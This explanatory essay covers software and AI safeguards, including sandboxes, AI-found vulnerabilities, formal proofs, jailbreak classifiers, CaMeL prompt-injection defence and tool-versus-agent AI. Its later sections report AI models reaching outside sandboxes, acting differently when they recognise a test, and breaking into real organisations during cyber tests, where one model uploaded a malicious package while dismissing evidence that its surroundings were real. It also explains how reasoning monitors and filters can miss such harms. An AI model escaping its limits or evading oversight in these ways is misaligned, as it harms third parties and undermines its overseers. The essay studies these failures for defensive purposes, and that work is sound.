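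The one flaw was in unsafe Rust, in a component that decodes images, and Google caught it before any public release. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers could not have exploited it because Android's memory allocator, a separate and simple defence, would have stopped them. Neither Rust's checks nor the allocator protects against a program that correctly follows a bad rule, such as one that lets any user open any file. Flaws outside memory safety now make up more than 80% of Android's total, so improving Rust's checks further would add little to Android's security.

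### Sandboxes and patches

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, in case it has flaws. Web browsers run the code that displays a page in a process that can't open the user's files. Google Chrome's designers estimated in 2008 that this design would have contained about 70% of the most severe flaws that other browsers had recently fixed. Developers now put AI agents in sandboxes for similar reasons.

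Patching removes a known flaw, but only on computers whose owners install the patch. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The affected hospitals hadn't installed the patch or had computers too old to receive it in time.

There is little evidence on how these defences rank against each other. The best-known comparison, *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Organisations that hardened their computers, by switching off unneeded features and choosing secure settings, were about six times less likely to have an incident. Those that promptly patched severe flaws had roughly half the risk. Those with multi-factor authentication on all important accounts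 were only about 29% less likely to have an incident.

These are correlations, and a firm that hardens every server probably takes other precautions too. Part of the gap between 29% for an organisation and 99% for an account exists because many intrusions don't involve a login. Self-reported coverage may also be wrong, and one forgotten account without the second step can be enough to let an intruder in. Intruders who can't log in may also try another method.

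### Attackers adapt and road hazards don't

Unlike the ice that winter tyres protect against, attackers respond to a safeguard by moving elsewhere, so the accounting formula can overstate what a safeguard prevents in computer security.

Suppose a group of companies has 100 intrusions a year, 60 through stolen passwords and 40 through unpatched servers. The companies then adopt hardware keys, which block every attack that uses a stolen password. If the blocked attackers give up, intrusions fall by 60%. If half of them get in through unpatched servers instead, intrusions fall by 30%, and if all of them do, intrusions don't fall at all. If attackers do switch, patching the servers would prevent more than the original 40 intrusions, because it would also stop the attackers who switched.

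Attackers can also switch victims. A company that installs keys may see its intrusions fall while a competitor's rise, and comparing the two companies would make this shift look like a large benefit. But switching takes time and money, and some attackers will give up. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many.

Google's records of zero-days are at least consistent with attackers moving to other targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which defines zero-days as vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public, counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 the year before. *Google GTIG* (Paganini, 2026) reports that exploitation of browsers, which vendors have spent years strengthening, fell to historic lows, while products for businesses accounted for a record 48% of the total. Attackers may have moved because businesses were more profitable, not because browsers were better defended.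 In either case, someone tracking only browsers would have missed the overall rise.

An adaptive opponent also weakens evidence from testing. A driverless car meets difficult scenes only as often as they occur on its roads, so a long clean record is informative. An attacker searches for an input that breaks a program and then uses it every time, so a flaw too rare to show up in testing can still make the program easy to break into. A proof covers every input, including that one, so it is more valuable in security than in driving.

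### What the seL4 proof established

The most famous proof of this kind is about seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls which other programs can use which parts of the machine, so a flaw in it can undo every other protection. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code does what its specification requires for every possible input, so the code never crashes or writes outside its memory. Later proofs showed that the kernel keeps programs apart unless someone has given them permission to communicate.

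Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, a system of 30 million lines, roughly the size of Linux, would take about 70,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher because, unlike Linux, seL4 was designed to be easy to verify.

The original proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked as described, and that a few hundred lines of assembly code and the start-up code were right. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but the proof still depended on the hardware. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that can let one program infer another's secrets. No proof about a kernel's C code could have ruled them out.

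The proof has held up well within its assumptions. In a US defence research programme, professional hackers started with control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran seL4, and could not break out of that compartment. The main limit on the proof's benefit in practice is that hardly any desktop computers or web servers run on seL4.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

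The number of known vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another tracker's count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in all of 2020, its previous record year, and that the company attributes the volume to language models.

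Finding such flaws takes broad skill. The model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the programmers intended and notice where the code does something else. Nobody could write this skill down as a list of rules. But counting vulnerabilities, like counting a doctor's errors, does not show how many of them lead to harm.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the most detailed public view of what happens after software flaws are found. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they can look for flaws in their own software. It also scans open-source projects itself. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives figures for the open-source scans up to May 22.

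| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed | 97 |

Of the reviewed candidates, 91% were real, but this measure is generous because Anthropic (2026) counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real. Claude also overrated the danger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a review for VulnCheck, found that among flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put only 51.3% there.

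In September, Garrity counted 202 flaws listed as fixed and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported without a confirmed fix. By November, VulnCheck counted 217 fixed and 4,866 reported without a confirmed fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Unresolved reports had more than doubled, while only 15 more flaws were listed as fixed.

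The ledger probably misses some fixes. Anthropic rarely updates it, and in September the company reported 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, about twice as many as the ledger showed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier found the data "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). But even if the true number of fixes were three times the November figure, most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed.

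Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check its findings before it reports them. The volunteers who maintain open-source software then have to check them again. Large companies do better. Anthropic says that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Their customers still have to install the patches, and Krebs reports that Microsoft's huge batches are straining corporate security teams.

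### How many of these flaws would have mattered?

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities. Suppose an AI finds 10,000 real flaws, and attackers would have exploited 1.4% of them, or 140. If maintainers fix 500 of the 10,000 (5%) without knowing which are dangerous, they will prevent the exploitation of about seven. A model that found twice as many flaws would not prevent any more exploitation if maintainers still had time to fix only 500.

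If maintainers could identify the most dangerous flaws, they could fix all 140 of them within their 500 and still have time for others. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams set priorities by evidence of exploitation, how exposed a system is and how much harm an intrusion would do, not by severity score alone. An AI that rates nine in ten flaws as severe makes it harder to set priorities, much as constant drug alerts make it harder for a doctor to notice the one that matters.

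The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4% as the total has grown. If the share really is stable, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. Some of this year's flaws are too new for attackers to have exploited yet.

AI skill seems to have prevented a specific harm in at least one case. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. This is a single success picked by the vendor, so it is weak evidence of how often AI prevents such harm.

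### Does discovery help defenders or attackers more?

Defenders can often search for flaws before attackers do. They have the source code and the right to change it, and once they remove a flaw, no attacker can use it on an updated copy. If AI can find most of the flaws in a program and its maintainers can fix them, the program gets harder to attack each year. Early data also suggest that defenders have the advantage. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's July finding that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping research more than exploitation.

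However, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and publishing a patch alerts attackers to the flaw it fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The group counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds (Greig, *Google*, 2026). (Google's counts are much lower than VulnCheck's percentage implies, presumably because Google uses a stricter standard.) Flaws that vendors had already patched drove the increase. The researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to learn from patches than to discover new flaws.

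Attackers can find new flaws as well. In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its own discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

The more likely attackers are to soon find the same flaws as a defender's AI, the more each fix achieves and the more urgent the danger from thousands of unfixed flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so separate searchers do sometimes find the same flaw. This probably becomes more common as more people run similar models on the same code.

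Using AI to find vulnerabilities should favour defenders of software that has active maintainers and updates itself, such as web browsers. It is likely to favour attackers of devices that nobody patches, such as old hospital scanners or factory controllers, at least until someone replaces them. The overall effect so far is unclear because the data cover vulnerabilities and exploits, and nobody has good figures for how many intrusions AI has prevented or caused.

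### Letting an untrusted author write the proof

A proof can rule out a whole kind of flaw in a program, so nobody has to find each instance separately. The obstacle has always been the labour of writing proofs, and AI can now do much of it.

A formal proof is a long series of small steps, each of which must follow one of a fixed set of logical rules. Finding the right steps can take great skill, but a short program, the proof checker, can check them mechanically and reject the proof if any step breaks a rule. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model's tendency to make things up does little damage here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Like Sha's fast sorting program, a careless or even hostile proof writer can waste time but can't get a wrong result accepted.

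Retrying is safe here because a correct proof checker never accepts a false proof, however many attempts the system makes. Most monitors lack this guarantee. A monitor that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions will probably let one through if the system keeps trying. If the proof checker had a bug, a million attempts might well hit on it, which is a good reason to keep the checker small enough for people to examine closely.

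*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 10, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the formal language Lean. The proofs cover the unmodified code that implements the Signal messaging protocol. They rest on specifications and a description of how the processor behaves, which people have to trust. This trusted text is about 26,000 lines long, or about 0.4% of the total. Among other properties, the proofs establish forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages.

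### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced a broader but shallower result on October 22. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use.

The project began with existing fuzz tests for these libraries. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted such tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Each specification required that the program never crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, whereas the test had checked only the inputs tried so far. Claude then had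 to prove that the program met the specification. If a bug in the library made that false, no proof could exist until someone fixed the bug.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times as many as the original seL4 proof. Line counts aren't a fair measure of achievement, since machine-written proofs can be long-winded and preventing crashes is a much weaker requirement than meeting a full specification. But seL4 took years of expert work, and almost nobody would have put that kind of effort into verifying 123 ordinary libraries.

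EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Anthropic's example of such a guarantee is for single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time.

A good deal lies outside this:

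- parts of a library that the test programs never call
- larger inputs, and programs that run several threads at once
- wrong answers that don't cause a crash, such as accepting a forged signature
- faults in the real processor or operating system, which the proofs replace with a model.

The benefit is also limited because the proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip that few personal computers use. Compiling the same library for another chip produces different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete program on x86, the family of chips in most PCs and servers. It was announced eight days later and covers one program instead of 239, and x86 instructions are notably harder to model.

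For now, the proofs may therefore protect people mostly through the bugs that Claude found while attempting them. OpenNET reports hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Fixing a bug in the source code helps every user who updates, whatever chip they have. This benefit depends on maintainers' patches, as it does in ordinary bug-hunting, but a completed proof also assures maintainers that no crash of the specified kind remains in that version.

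### Who checks the specification?

A proof checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the written statement. Suppose an AI has to prove a sorting program correct, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

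Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if this work still takes skill, but the sorting example suggests they are right. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but doesn't feel much confidence on hearing that a system has been formally verified, because people mean such different things by it.

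The October and November projects dealt with this in different ways. Anthropic and Theorem required only that a library not crash. Everyone wants that, so the requirement is hard to get wrong, but it leaves out most of what a library should do. The Signal project aimed to prove the properties that users care about. A person helped write the specifications, and agents wrote the proofs on their own. Reading 26,000 lines is far easier than reading 6.5 million, but it is still a substantial job for experts, and the proof checker would not catch a mistake in those lines.

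## Can narrow safeguards make a general-purpose AI model safe?

Engineers can write "do not hit the car ahead" as an inequality, because a collision means that the gap between two cars has reached zero. The requirement in Claude's proofs about software libraries, "never crash", is just as definite. But nobody has a formula for "do not cause harm", which is what people want from a general-purpose model that might draft a letter, run a database and answer a medical question.

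*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an AI agent whose job is to stop a database from running out of disk space. The agent finds a folder of backups labelled "active", misunderstands the label and deletes the only copies the company could have used to restore its data. It has permission to delete files there, and the command is valid. The same command would be useful if the folder held old backups that nobody needed, so a rule that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

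Developers train the model to behave well, add filters trained to detect particular kinds of misuse, and restrict the model's use of tools with fixed rules. The fixed rules are the easiest to verify but cover the smallest share of possible harms.

### Training the model to behave

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then give it a huge number of conversations and tasks, people or other models grade what it does, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Refusing to help build a weapon earns a high grade, and so does helping with chemistry homework. Anthropic has also written a constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Under it, for instance, Claude should act the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

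Training of this kind affects everything the model does, including tasks that nobody foresaw, but it only changes the probability of unsafe behavior. Anthropic measures one such probability by giving models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help them finish. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. If an agent faced 100 such scenarios, each with an independent 3.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Such situations are presumably far less frequent in ordinary work.

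*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) probably describes the same test. Recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they misbehaved there far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, so some of the failures may come from models not knowing where the boundary is.

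Models may behave better in tests than in real use, because they often recognize a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an investigator using interpretability tools found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the 3.1% for the effect of test recognition.

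Training also has to balance refusing too much against refusing too little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

### Filters for particular kinds of misuse

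Trained refusals do much worse against people trying to defeat them. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons information. The model refused 14% of them with its training alone and over 95% once Anthropic added filters.

These filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, are separate language models. Anthropic writes a list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. Another model then writes many example conversations on each topic, and the classifiers learn from them. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

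A classifier's job is about as narrow as that of automatic braking, but nobody can prove that the classifier works. The line between allowed and forbidden content is written in ordinary English, and the classifier has only learned to approximate it. With the 2025 version, the model also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and running the filters added 23.7% to the computation required.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reduces both drawbacks by checking conversations in two stages. Every conversation first goes through a probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needed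 about 3.5% as much computing as the older design. If the older filters added roughly 24% to the cost of running a model, the new ones would add less than 1%.

The probe and the classifier work well together partly because they make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair caught more attacks than two classifiers did.

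It is less certain how much harder the new system is to defeat. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system and counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but this count alone doesn't establish that.

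The older design's history is also a reason for caution. In the original study, 405 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every forbidden question. Attackers later found four universal jailbreaks against a version of the design that refused far fewer ordinary requests. The new system has withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks, though Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

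Even an imperfect filter can let a company offer a model's benefits to far more people. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Broad filters interfere with legitimate requests more often than narrow ones. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and they sent flagged requests to a weaker model. The Decoder reports that over 95% of sessions were unaffected, though several in a hundred could still have been affected. Cybersecurity is especially hard to filter because a defender looking for a flaw to fix asks much the same questions as an attacker looking for one to exploit. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily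 chose a wider safety margin and accepted more false alarms while it worked on reducing them.

### Fixed rules around the tools

An agent can only affect the world through its tools, such as a program that sends email or issues refunds. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker argues that developers should control those tools from outside the agent with exact rules. Brooker gives the example of a shop that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. If software outside the agent enforces this rule, the shop knows the most it could lose on refunds, no matter how badly the agent behaves or who has tricked it.

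Brooker works on products of this kind at Amazon Web Services, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It assumes that someone writes the right rule. The sample policy in the same article permits refunds under $500. On its own, that would let an agent issue a thousand refunds of $499, because it limits the size of each refund but not the total. Amazon's product can also translate policies from plain English into its formal language, which saves work but adds a step where the meaning can change.

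Rules about tools also can't detect whether the agent is acting on its user's wishes. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides an instruction in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. If the instruction is to send an email, a simple permission rule won't block it, because sending email is a permitted action.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses prompt injection by separating planning from reading. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. One model, the planner, receives only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A second model reads the email and returns the address,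 but it can't use any tools. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger, the planner never receives it and so doesn't add that step to the program.

The email could still give a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each piece of data came from. A policy can then require the assistant to ask before sending email to any address the user doesn't already trust.

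This separation guarantees what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's actions always follow a plan the planner made from trusted information alone. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new step, however persuasive a hidden instruction is. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the plan is sensible or that the user's request was harmless.

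Some tasks don't fit this design, because an agent sometimes has to read a document before it can choose its next step. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss when they tested CaMeL on teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They also measured how often hidden instructions succeeded, using 949 attacked tasks for each model with all the optional policies switched off.

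| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that still worked all crossed from one agent to another. Text that one agent treated as untrusted data reached the next agent as part of its instructions, so the guarantee for each agent didn't cover the team as a whole. When Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the tracking across agents, no attack succeeded.

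The bottom row weakens the case for fixed rules, because GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Judged on this test alone, CaMeL would make the best model less useful and no safer. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a study in which large-scale testing with attackers who adapt broke every leading model. The result is therefore little evidence of how GPT-5.5 would fare against a persistent attacker who adapts.

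Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's optional policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes in a banking test. They also point out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and they found gaps in the tracking. Their own system has a machine-checked soundness proof. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) reports that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time and have no natural way to express a requirement about a whole run, such as "whatever you unlock, lock again before you finish".

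Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Willison thinks is a lot to expect of ordinary users. If an assistant keeps asking for approval, its user will get into the habit of clicking "yes", just as doctors get into the habit of dismissing drug alerts.

None of these rules would have stopped the agent in He and Yu's example from deleting the backups, since it was authorised to delete files and nobody had tricked it. He and Yu propose a panel of AI checkers with different underlying models and roles, which must approve each risky action. On 500 invented scenarios, a single AI checker approved 18.5% of the unsafe actions and the panel approved 0.3%, with a few seconds' delay. They left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results, so the panel would probably do worse in practice. The panel is also another learned safeguard, and there is no proof that it will block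 unsafe actions.

### When the boundary and the model both failed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The filters that protect Anthropic's released models were off, as is standard in such tests.

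The connection was a failure of a simple boundary, and Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it also blamed the models. It found biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, in which a model kept pursuing its task even though doing so could cause harm.

The models failed to different degrees. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.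 An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that the attack was real, but in most re-runs it carried on.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. They required both the boundary and the model's judgement to fail, much as an accident at Sizewell B would require both shutdown systems to fail. Unlike at Sizewell B, nobody at Anthropic had a good estimate of how likely the model was to fail. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low, and its audits before release gave no warning of anything this serious. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

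Anthropic also checked which of its other safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and a tool that checks an agent's actions before they run would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the surroundings as simulated based on that reasoning. A driverless car has the same weakness when its safety layer relies on the learned driver's perception. The monitor would have been more useful if it had assessed the evidence independently of the model's reasoning.

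The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise but deliberately left internet access on, so there was no boundary to fail. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want a proof that covers an AI's effects on the world, and not just the software around it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the approach. It has three components:

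- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes in terms of the world model
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, open to checking, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid, where the frequency should stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The world model would contain equations for the power stations and lines, with ranges for demand, wind and equipment faults. The specification might require the chance of leaving the frequency band in any hour to be below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the AI meets this requirement. If the real grid behaved in a way the world model ruled out, a runtime monitor could switch to a fallback controller, as in Simplex.

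The proof is only one part of the resulting guarantee. Let m be the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, s the chance that the specification leaves out a serious harm, and ε the chance of failure that the proof allows. Then

chance of harm ≤ m + s + ε

If m and s are each 1% and ε is one in a billion, the bound is about 2%, and a perfect proof would barely lower it. The terms m and s have the same effect as a shared mistake in Littlewood and Rushby's formula. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that guarantees vary in strength. At the weak end of their scale, the world model is itself an opaque trained network, while stronger versions use models people can inspect.

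Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue more boldly in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only path to controllable AI that surpasses humans. A sufficiently capable AI, they argue, could get around any safeguard that depends on outwitting it, but no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. In their plan, AI would turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and write a proof that the code meets human requirements. People would have to trust only a small proof checker. Computer chips could also block code that came without a proof.

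However intelligent an AI is, it can't make a proven theorem false, but it could still do harm wherever the theorem's assumptions are false. The seL4 proofs, for example, relied on an assumption about hardware that turned out to be false. A very capable AI would be good at finding such assumptions.

The largest public project based on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed it with three strands: tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, AI systems that would use those tools, and trials on practical problems such as electricity grids and medicine supply chains. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a planned second phase of the AI strand, in which a new organisation would have built such systems, and put more effort into the tools because general-purpose models were improving so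 quickly. The programme aims for guarantees about particular jobs, such as running a grid, where there is a list of variables to keep within limits, and a general-purpose assistant has no comparable list.

### Objections from the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs will not protect people from the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. The worst threats, such as an engineered pandemic, involve human bodies and whole societies, yet biologists still struggle to simulate a single simple cell. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of its starting conditions. And a proof about a machine's design is of little use to a buyer unless somebody keeps checking that the machine still matches the design.

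Supporters, including Omohundro, reply that engineers already build safe machines without modelling every atom. They use cautious models that estimate the limits of what could happen instead of predicting exactly what will. For example, a driver can keep a safe distance from the car in front without a theory of how its driver behaves. Similarly, a world model can use wide ranges of possible values where knowledge is poor. As for inspection, hardware could detect tampering and shut itself down.

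Safeguards can also control a step that a catastrophe depends on, which avoids the need to model the catastrophe itself. Nobody can prove which DNA sequences would start a pandemic, but it is feasible to prove that a DNA-making machine will only make sequences from an approved list. This is a good solution where such a step exists. However, it is again a narrow safeguard, and like others it holds up some harmless uses, since a scientist with a harmless new sequence would have to wait for approval. There is also no equivalent machine to restrict for harms that an AI can do through conversation, such as manipulating a voter or giving a patient bad advice.

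Dickson also doubted that AI would make verification much easier before it was too late. AI has written proofs for 123 libraries and for Signal's code, so that objection has not held up for software. The difficulty of writing proofs is no longer a strong reason to dismiss the programme.

Making proofs easier to produce does much less to address the other objections. In the formula, it reduces ε but does not change m or s. AI can help write world models too, but someone still has to compare them with reality, and rare events provide little data for that. The difficulty with specifications may even become more prominent, because researchers can now prove that systems meet far more requirements, but nobody has a formal statement of "do not manipulate the user".

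Proofs that take little effort to produce are more useful for the software around a general-purpose model. Garby and colleagues have already verified the program that runs their agent, and developers could do the same for permission checkers and sandboxes. A computer can also check a network's configuration to confirm that no connection leads from a test machine to the internet. Running this check before each test could have prevented all four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment. It would not have helped in the British test, because the institute had chosen to allow the connection.

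## Does the evidence favour AI tools over AI agents?

If the Claude models in those cybersecurity tests had only been able to give advice, they could not have broken into anyone's systems, because a person would have had to read each suggestion and carry it out. Some researchers think powerful AI should always be tool AI, which answers or advises while a human decides and acts. Agent AI chooses and carries out actions towards a goal.

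### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on how to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. The argument's main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the software has no goal it could advance by tricking the driver.

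In Karnofsky's account, both kinds of AI first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user, including the action's probable results and the alternatives. Where programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought this would make a very capable AI much safer and still extraordinarily useful. He also expected it to be the normal way to build one, since nearly all software already worked like this.

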